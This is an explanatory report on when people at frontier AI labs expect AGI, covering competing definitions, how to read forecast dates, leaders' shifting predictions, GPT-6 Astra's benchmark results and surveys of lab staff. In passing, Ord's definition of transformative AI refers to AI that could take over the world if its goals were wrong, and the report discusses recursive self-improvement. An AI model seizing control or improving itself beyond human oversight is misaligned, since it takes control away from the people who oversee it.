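# When people inside frontier AI labs expect AGI, and how they act on it

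## What AGI means in these forecasts, and how to read a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of them were founded to pursue AGI. OpenAI's charter commits it to trying to build safe AGI directly. DeepMind, the London start-up that Google bought in 2014, had the same aim from the beginning. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis on the plan: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else."

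Most of the people who run frontier AI labs, and many who work in them, expect AGI within a few years. People in the field call such an expectation a timeline. It can affect what a company builds and whether an employee saves for retirement, changes jobs or has a child. But a year alone conveys very little, because two people who both say "2029" may have different events in mind, or expect the same event with very different confidence.

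### The definitions behind the dates

OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, has the best-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on paid work, and a system could fail at many jobs and still meet it. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by wages, hours or occupations, and it doesn't exclude physical work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson responded by asking which humans these systems would be smarter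 than, and at what.

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can also work on their own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the phrases "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" and "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic's standard is much higher than the charter's, which mentions only "humans", but it doesn't depend on how many jobs the system could take over.

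Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so high scores on narrow tests are not enough. Kanchwala also describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein test," in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein had by 1915. The test is meant to check for invention, so a system that had absorbed every textbook and could apply all of it perfectly might still fail.

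Academic surveys of AI researchers use other terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every" makes this far stricter than OpenAI's "most", and "more cheaply" adds a cost condition that the labs' definitions lack. Full automation of labour is the point when all human occupations become fully automatable. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), respondents to one 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, though one would expect the two dates to be close because occupations are made of tasks. An older survey used HLMI differently, to mean machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person.

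The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the word AGI and forecasts narrower milestones instead. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one often-used milestone, the Automated Coder, as an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone concerns one occupation at one company, so it could be reached while most of the economy stayed much the same. The group's nearest equivalent to AGI is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its working test is whether the system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months of preparation and a large technology company's resources.

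Some forecasters define their milestone by its consequences instead. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad timelines* (2026), gives dates for "transformative AI", loosely AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that this is as vague as AGI. Ord agreed that it was vague but thought a precise milestone had its own drawback. If the milestone is replacing 99% of fully remote jobs, for example, the forecast depends on the last 1%, including jobs that people keep for legal or personal reasons, which have no bearing on the dangers he wants to plan for.

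It can also be unclear whether a forecaster means that a system exists, that people use it widely, or that it has changed the economy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so electrification is a poor guide to how long the delay would be for AGI. Agreed definitions would not end the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

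### One system, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the choice of definition matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports launch scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar environments. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Its launch scores were lower on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use (59.3%), and AutomationBench, a test of professional work (41.4%).

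*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI. OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026). One can make a case for Brockman's view under the charter's definition, because Astra works through browsers, spreadsheets and forms by itself, often faster than a person, and a great deal of paid office work consists of such tasks. The 41.4% benchmark score counts against that case, but not decisively, because a benchmark is not a representative sample of the economy's work. Physical work is a harder problem for it if "most economically valuable work" is taken literally.

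Under HLMI the verdict is plainly no. "Every task" fails on a single exception, and Astra cannot fix a roof.

Astra is also not AGI by Hassabis's standard, or at least not yet. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, a specific part of what people mean by general intelligence. He expected Astra to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Astra cannot take the Einstein test because its training data runs more than a century past 1911, so somebody would have to train a different system from scratch.

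The criterion for the Automated Coder is what a company would choose, so no exam score could show that an AI had met it. Shortly before Astra came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that AI was making software engineers at the labs about twice as fast, and that the milestone corresponded to a speedup of roughly twenty times (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). By those estimates, Astra would have had to increase the speedup about tenfold to reach the milestone.

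Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". Ord is less dismissive. He compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud. From the valley, "inside the cloud" is a useful concept, and the hikers are right to pack ropes for it, but once the mist starts to thicken around them, nobody can say at which step they entered. The comparison seems about right for late 2026, which means that a forecast of "AGI" without a definition has become nearly impossible to score.

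### Median, most likely year, target and deadline

Suppose the definition is fixed. A careful forecaster still does not have a year in mind so much as a spread of probability over many years. Take someone who, at the end of 2026, holds these beliefs:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year | Chance in that year if it has not come earlier |
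|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% | 19% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% | 18% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% | 19% |
| Later | 43% | | |

The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The probabilities add up to 47% by the end of 2029 and pass 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030. The forecaster could honestly give either year, but even if they answer "2027", they think there is an 80% chance that AGI will *not* arrive that year, and they put 43% on dates after 2030.

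Confusing the most likely year with the median has already produced bad headlines. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027, while the median was 2028. By January 2026 the median had moved to the end of 2030. Several newspapers then compared the old most likely year with new median-based figures, which made the change look bigger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains the errors. As Ord described it in March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at top-expert level peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, the 10th percentile was 2027, and the 90th was some time after 2050. Ord thinks a minister who heard all this would conclude that Kokotajlo had "no idea when it will happen", and that this would be a better summary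 than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

A target, such as OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher, expresses an intention rather than a forecast. Managers often set targets they think they will probably miss, because an ambitious date makes people hurry. Readers therefore can't infer a median forecast from a target without knowing how likely the people who set it think they are to meet it.

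A deadline is the date by which somebody wants their preparations finished, and it depends on how bad it would be to be late as well as on the forecast. If the forecaster in the table will accept no more than a 20% risk of AGI arriving first, the preparations have to be complete by the end of 2027, a little over two years before the median. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should act, even while believing that it probably won't erupt. So someone who acts as though AGI were due in 2027 may not expect it then.

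Dates can also be conditional. Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely has reason to expect a later date than the published one.

### From a median to a yearly chance

For a decision about this year, the useful number is often the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. The last column of the table shows this rate. Between 2027 and 2030, the probability assigned to each year falls by half, while the hazard rate stays close to 19%. Later years are assigned less probability mainly because AGI may already have arrived by then.

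If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years without AGI is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At the median that chance is one half, which gives

*h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*).

At a constant rate, a median three years away therefore means about a 21% chance each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already (0.794 × 0.794 × 0.794 is roughly 0.5). A median ten years away means about 7%. These rates make the gap between the two camps look less absolute, because someone with a three-year median still expects a 10% chance of no AGI after ten years, and someone with a ten-year median expects a 19% chance of AGI within three.

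This conversion is only rough, because hardly anyone believes the yearly chance of AGI is constant. If it were, the most likely year would always be the coming one, and the median would still be three years off after a year without AGI. People in the labs have reasons to expect the chance to change. It could rise as AI takes over more AI research, and fall if chips, energy or investment run short. Someone unsure how hard AGI is to build should also lower the yearly chance with each year that passes without it, because each such year is evidence that it is hard.

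Converting Kokotajlo's four-year median to a constant rate gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, but the rate in his forecast changes over time. Ord splits the forecast by American presidential term: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. That works out at roughly 11% a year until January 2029, 15% a year in the next term and 10% a year in the one after. The constant rate is too high for the first year, which Kokotajlo put at about 10%. It also makes a late arrival look much too unlikely, with about a 1% chance that AGI is more than 25 years away, compared with Kokotajlo's 10%.

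## What lab leaders predict and how their dates have moved

Lab leaders rarely publish a spread of probabilities like Kokotajlo's. They name a year or a range in an interview, usually without saying how confident they are. Most of their dates came closer during 2025 and 2026, but their definitions of AGI often changed too, so it's hard to tell how much anyone changed their mind.

### Sam Altman

In a December 2024 interview, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". He expected the world to go on much as before when AGI came, with many of the dangers coming later, during a long transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Alex Heath, who reported the interview for The Verge, saw this as an attempt to lower expectations, since OpenAI had written nearly two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity".

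The following month he told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends on 20 January 2029, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, he also told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and that each of the five levels on OpenAI's scale of progress would be called AGI by some people. In a blog post the next day he wrote that he was confident OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but he didn't say what that understanding was. Rumours then spread that OpenAI had already made the breakthrough in secret, and Fortune (2025) reported that he told fans to lower their expectations.

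In late 2025, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports that he expected AI to make scientific discoveries beyond human reach in "another couple of years", and that he would then start to call it superintelligence. This is a harder milestone than the one he dated for Bloomberg, so the seemingly later date doesn't show that he pushed his forecast back.

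In early 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably no big one. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, on techyes.pages.dev, reproduces both remarks. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, OpenAI's longest-standing large backer, thought AGI was not "anywhere close", according to *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* (2026). In July Altman said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was near the threshold, as Long Yue reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn.

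Altman gave his most specific date in August 2026, when OpenAI's leaders spoke to Time for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). He estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). Because the forecast is about an internal declaration, OpenAI could meet it by its own standard, with a system that nobody outside the company had used or tested. Around the time of Astra's release, Altman told another podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would have no significance (Information Age).

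Altman may not have changed his mind between saying "probably before January 2029" and later giving the date December 2026. The first statement sets only an outer limit, and somebody who said it in 2025 could already have thought 2026 quite likely.

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Altman said the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, had arrived. But in a podcast released on 6 December, he said that humanity was still "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) also reports that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. He seems fairly sure that AGI is here or almost here, and much less sure what happens in the three years after it.

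### Greg Brockman and the replies to him

In spring 2026 Brockman said OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. This is hard to turn into a date, because the last 20% of a project can take longer than the first 80%. By early September he had stopped talking about how far OpenAI had left to go, though he made stronger claims on some occasions than on others.

OpenAI president Greg Brockman made the boldest claim. OpenAI describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and by that standard he said "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He was vaguer before the launch, when he said that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold" (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).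 He told reporters that he had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

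Brockman's main argument was about computer use. Until recently, an AI system could use a program only if somebody had built a connection between them, and many programs had no way to connect. A model that reads the screen and operates a mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program a person can. Brockman told Stratechery that he had wanted this since November 2015, before OpenAI had properly started.

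Brockman's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman considered this an engineering question. He didn't think it mattered whether a system adapts to its user's needs by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself. Notes had already worked far better than he would have expected.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on its unfamiliar turn-based games and drew a more cautious conclusion. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The score rose to 99.9% when the foundation used OpenAI's own features for keeping Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compressing long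 sessions.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this gap as a serious problem for the claim. The gap is a good reason to print 99.9% only alongside the other figure. It doesn't show that the higher score was meaningless, because the second set-up gave Astra a better memory of its own work but no extra knowledge of the games. However, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra could not do at launch.

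The most impressive result was how quickly Astra learned. In the second set-up, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize drew the comparison group from about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. The foundation had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines. It still declined to call Astra AGI, because the foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

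Academic critics objected to the claim itself. Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation researcher at Sydney, told Information Age that AGI had "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She did not believe that Astra was AGI because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it by. That is a strong reason to reject Brockman's confidence, and equally any confidence that he is wrong. Toby Walsh's prediction about the eight-year-old is easier to test. If a serious search found no trivial task that Astra fails, Walsh would have lost the argument.

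Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Huang for never saying what he meant by AGI. It also criticises Marcus for arguing from a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence, instead of a definition he had helped to write.

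### Dario Amodei

At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that "by 2026 or 2027" there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Anthropic gave the US government a similar date soon afterwards. Other reports of his remarks there give "two to three years", which would mean 2027 or early 2028. He had been more cautious than either version three months earlier in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

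Amodei's 2026 forecasts are more explicit about probability. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further off. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within ten years. He also had a hunch that it would take one to three years, but described this as more like a coin toss. His main technical doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. AI companies can train models intensively on problems where a computer can verify the answer, and Amodei expected, but was not certain, that the resulting skill would carry over to other work.

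If the hunch means a median three years away, the two probabilities fit together well, since a constant yearly chance would then give about 90% within ten years. This forecast is somewhat later than his flat "2026 or 2027", since it leaves an even chance that powerful AI has not arrived by early 2029. He may have believed this all along and named dates earlier because interviewers who ask for a date tend to get one, whereas Patel had asked for probabilities.

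### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

Hassabis has made the clearest revision of any lab leader, because he has kept roughly the same demanding definition of AGI throughout. In March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. According to Kanchwala's account of a Wall Street Journal profile, his estimate was three to five years earlier in 2026 and had fallen to two to three years by October. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the Journal.

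In calendar years, Hassabis's window went from 2030–2035, to roughly 2029–2031, to late 2028–late 2029. The near end barely changed during 2026, because most of the drop from "three years" to "two" is the time that passed between the interviews. The far end came forward by more than a year. So he has mainly become more confident that AGI won't take long, while his view of how soon it could come has changed little. Kanchwala notes that other outlets quote longer windows from Hassabis's appearances at Davos and at an AI summit in India in February. If those are right, the Journal's figures understate how far he moved in 2026.

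Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman and is its chief AGI scientist, has hardly changed his forecast in fifteen years. In 2011 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In December 2025 he gave the same odds, for the same date, of minimal AGI, which can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He expected it to take several more years to reach full AGI, which can do everything that human minds have managed, including developing new theories in physics and composing great works of music.

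Hassabis's standard is much closer to Legg's full AGI, because his Einstein test requires a new theory in physics. The two founders are therefore further apart than "2028" and "2028 or 2029" suggest. Hassabis now expects the comparable milestone sooner than Legg does, unless Legg has also brought his date forward since.

### Elon Musk and Meta's leaders

Musk, who founded xAI, gives the earliest dates. In late 2024 he predicted AI more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, and put the chance that AI would exceed all human intelligence combined by 2030 at "100%". At Davos in January 2026 he predicted AI smarter than any person by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity in 2030 or 2031. In the thirteen months between the forecasts, the nearer date slipped by one or two years and the further one hardly changed. Musk doesn't say what "smarter"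 includes, so people could disagree about whether AI has already reached his first milestone or is still far from it.

Mark Zuckerberg has committed many billions of dollars to building superintelligence at Meta and named a division after it. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "in sight" but gave no year, so there is no date to revise. Yann LeCun, who remained Meta's chief AI scientist for several months afterward, thought the industry's main approach could not produce superintelligence.

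### The case for later dates

Some of the people usually listed as dissenters don't disagree about dates. Gizmodo describes Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, as a "non-believer" who called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". But in February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within twelve to eighteen months, a prediction as early as any from OpenAI or Anthropic. He objects to building systems that people might not be able to control.

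Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, disagrees. In October 2025, when he was running his own education start-up, he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He used something close to OpenAI's original definition, a system that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person, and complained that people had quietly dropped physical work from it. The AI agents of the time could not use computers properly, did not remember what a user had told them and lacked common sense in ways that were hard to pin down. He thought these problems could all be solved, but that it would take about ten years.

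He also argued from experience. At Tesla he had watched self-driving cars go from an impressive demonstration to something almost good enough, and stay there. Raising a system's reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and reaching 99.9% takes about as much again. If rare mistakes are serious in office work, as they are in driving, a striking demonstration is weak evidence of when companies will let AI do a job unsupervised.

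Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left to found Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. In November 2025 he gave a range of five to twenty years for a system that can learn as well as a person and would become superhuman as a result. He argues that models generalise much worse than people, which is why they score extremely well on difficult tests but make silly mistakes in ordinary use, such as bringing back one bug while fixing another. A teenager can learn to drive with around ten hours of practice, without millions of examples. If that difference comes from something basic about how models learn, more computing power for today's methods won't remove it, and the field will have to wait for a new idea.

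LeCun has the most fundamental objection, because he considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, however useful they are. He left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to build "world models", systems that learn to predict what happens in a physical environment and use those predictions to plan. He argues that text contains too little information to learn this from. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text, and the child's data include how objects fall, break and get stuck. Language models can describe such things fluently without having learned them. LeCun also dislikes the term AGI, because he thinks human intelligence is itself quite specialised.

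Karpathy and Sutskever gave their dates before the advances of 2026, and part of Karpathy's list is now outdated. Agents now use computers, often faster than people do, and written notes have partly solved the memory problem. As early as February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically had worked since. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 counts against Sutskever's argument, because the benchmark directly measures learning from little experience in a new environment, and Astra beat the typical person. Sutskever could reply that the games are small and tidy, as ARC Prize itself says.

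The argument about reliability has held up better. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of professional work, is what you'd expect from a system that can do nearly any step of an office job but can't yet be trusted to do the whole job alone. LeCun's argument has scarcely been tested, since neither the mathematics results nor the computer use required a model to handle physical objects. In speaking of "medium-sized breakthroughs", Altman himself concedes the dissenters' basic point that something was still missing in early 2026. He and Sutskever disagree about how long it will take to find the missing pieces.

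### Which disagreements are about facts

| Person | Date of statement | What the date refers to | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AGI, "a very sloppy term" | Probably before January 2029 |
| Sam Altman | August 2026 | AGI inside OpenAI, by the company's own judgement | By the end of 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | September 2026 | Systems "generally smarter than humans" | 2026 |
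| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Even odds by 2027–2029; 90% by 2036 |
| Demis Hassabis | March 2025 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2030–2035 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The same | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg | December 2025 | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Even odds by 2028 |
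| Elon Musk | January 2026 | Smarter than any single person | 2026 or 2027 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Superintelligence | None given ("in sight") |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | Learns as well as a person | 2030–2045 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Any economically valuable task | About 2035 |
| Yann LeCun | Since leaving Meta | Human-level intelligence, including about the physical world | None given; not from language models alone |

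One way to sort these disagreements is to ask whether two people would describe Astra, or next year's model, the same way without using the word AGI. If they would, they disagree about what the word means.

Brockman and ARC Prize would easily pass that test. They quote the same scores and agree that the model is a large advance, and ARC Prize calls the result "a major milestone", but only one of them thinks this is enough to call the model AGI. Altman and Nadella may be in the same position, though Nadella would probably describe the models' usefulness more modestly. Much of the debate in September 2026 was of this kind.

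Hassabis and Sutskever disagree about when a similar kind of system will arrive. Both mean one that can learn and discover things as a person can, but Hassabis's predicted range ends in 2029, about a year before Sutskever's begins. They can't both be right unless one of them later loosens his definition. Amodei and LeCun also disagree on a factual question, whether systems built around language models can reach expert level across most fields, and their dispute doesn't depend on whether the result is called AGI.

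Karpathy's and Brockman's dates are about nine years apart, partly because they count different things. Karpathy includes physical work and wants the system to do whole jobs reliably, while Brockman is impressed by the range of tasks that Astra can attempt. Even for office work alone, it is unclear how long it will take to get from attempting a job to being trusted with it. Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars suggests many years, but agents' rapid improvement at coding between late 2025 and early 2026 suggests it could take far less time, at least where a computer can check the work.

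Musk predicts that a machine will exceed the combined intelligence of humanity in 2030 or 2031. This forecast fits in neither group, because nobody has proposed a way to measure that intelligence or to tell when a machine has exceeded it.

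## What is known about the expectations of ordinary lab staff

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of when frontier lab employees expect AGI. Claims about what "people in the labs" believe therefore rely heavily on what leaders say, who may not be typical, and on employees who volunteered an opinion. Some other evidence is better, but it either covers one organisation or is about something other than when AGI will arrive.

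OpenAI's employees used to vote every year on when AGI would arrive, according to *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020). Their guesses varied widely, and half the lab thought AGI was likely within 15 years, or by around 2035. The staff mostly treated the vote as a fun way to bond, and OpenAI was a far smaller company then. No later results seem to be public.

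### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the averages: employees thought AI could do the work that fills 75% of their working hours by 2030, and American workers thought 28%.

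The 91% figure doesn't measure how many staff expect AGI by 2030, because a system could make one Nobel-level discovery without being much good at anything else. Doing 80% of an Anthropic employee's job is closer to AGI, and fewer employees expect that. HLMI and the AI Futures Project's remote-work test are stricter still, since they require complete automation. Under those definitions, Anthropic's staff could be fairly evenly divided on whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

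People who answered may also differ from people who didn't. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who found 5,567 Anthropic employees listed on LinkedIn on 28 July. If that is about right, 24% of the company took part. Fewer than half of all staff would expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 only if fewer than 37% of those who didn't answer expected one. That would make them slightly more sceptical than the general public, which is hard to believe of people who chose to work at Anthropic. The result about doing 80% of one's job is less secure, because a much smaller difference between the two groups could turn the majority into a minority.

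Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among staff and the public. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how the labour market would respond. When the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy, the median result for American GDP growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Those figures depend on the model as well as the answers, and many employees might not endorse 17.1% if asked directly.

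Anthropic ran the survey itself, and its employees know that their chief executive expects powerful AI soon, so some may have given answers closer to his view. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could have quite different views.

### Interviews with lab and academic researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, spoke to people at several labs. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

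Only 14% of the people Field and colleagues invited took part, but how they chose whom to invite probably matters more. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", approached researchers from workshops on topics such as self-improving models, and asked contacts and early interviewees to suggest others. These methods are good for finding people who have thought hard about AI doing AI research, but they reveal little about how many lab employees rarely think about it. The team did deliberately look for people who disagreed with the prevailing view.

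They asked how AI would speed up AI research and whether to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better and better AI until the process no longer needs people. None of their 14 core questions was about when AGI will arrive. Seventeen of the 25 described much the same route to automated research. AI would first become very good at programming, then take over parts of research, and finally run the whole research cycle.

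The researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to AGI through gradual improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought progress would require new ideas. They were also more sceptical that automated research would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do. Former lab employees had mixed views.

The split between labs and universities has exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One researcher at a frontier lab expected gradual change and criticised the "all or nothing" picture in which somebody suddenly gets self-improvement to work. Another said that the labs employ people who don't believe in AGI. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Only 14 interviewees had never worked at a frontier lab, so at least two of those 16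 were current or former lab staff.

Field and colleagues report that the researchers disagreed about dates but give no figures, though a couple of quotations imply a year. One lab researcher planned on the assumption that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate would keep doubling every four months, a trend that comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The researcher thought that tasks taking a person 40 hours were perhaps five doublings away, or about 20 months, which implies spring 2027. A PhD student at Stanford expected AI to find much more efficient ways to do pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, within one or two years, which implies autumn 2027 at the latest.

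Neither milestone is AGI. The student's date is about as early as the lab researcher's, even though the student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field. This fits the study's broader finding that interviewees agreed fairly well about how AI would start to do research and disagreed much more about what would follow.

All seven lab researchers said that people at their companies regularly discuss recursive self-improvement, but seven is a very small sample. Even if Field and colleagues had picked them at random, a unanimous answer would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 65% of staff would say the same (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The classification of views is also somewhat uncertain. Field developed the categories alone and used Anthropic's model Claude to sort interviewees' positions for the charts. Nobody measured how often a second person would have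 sorted them the same way.

### Pacing the Frontier

Far more employees signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

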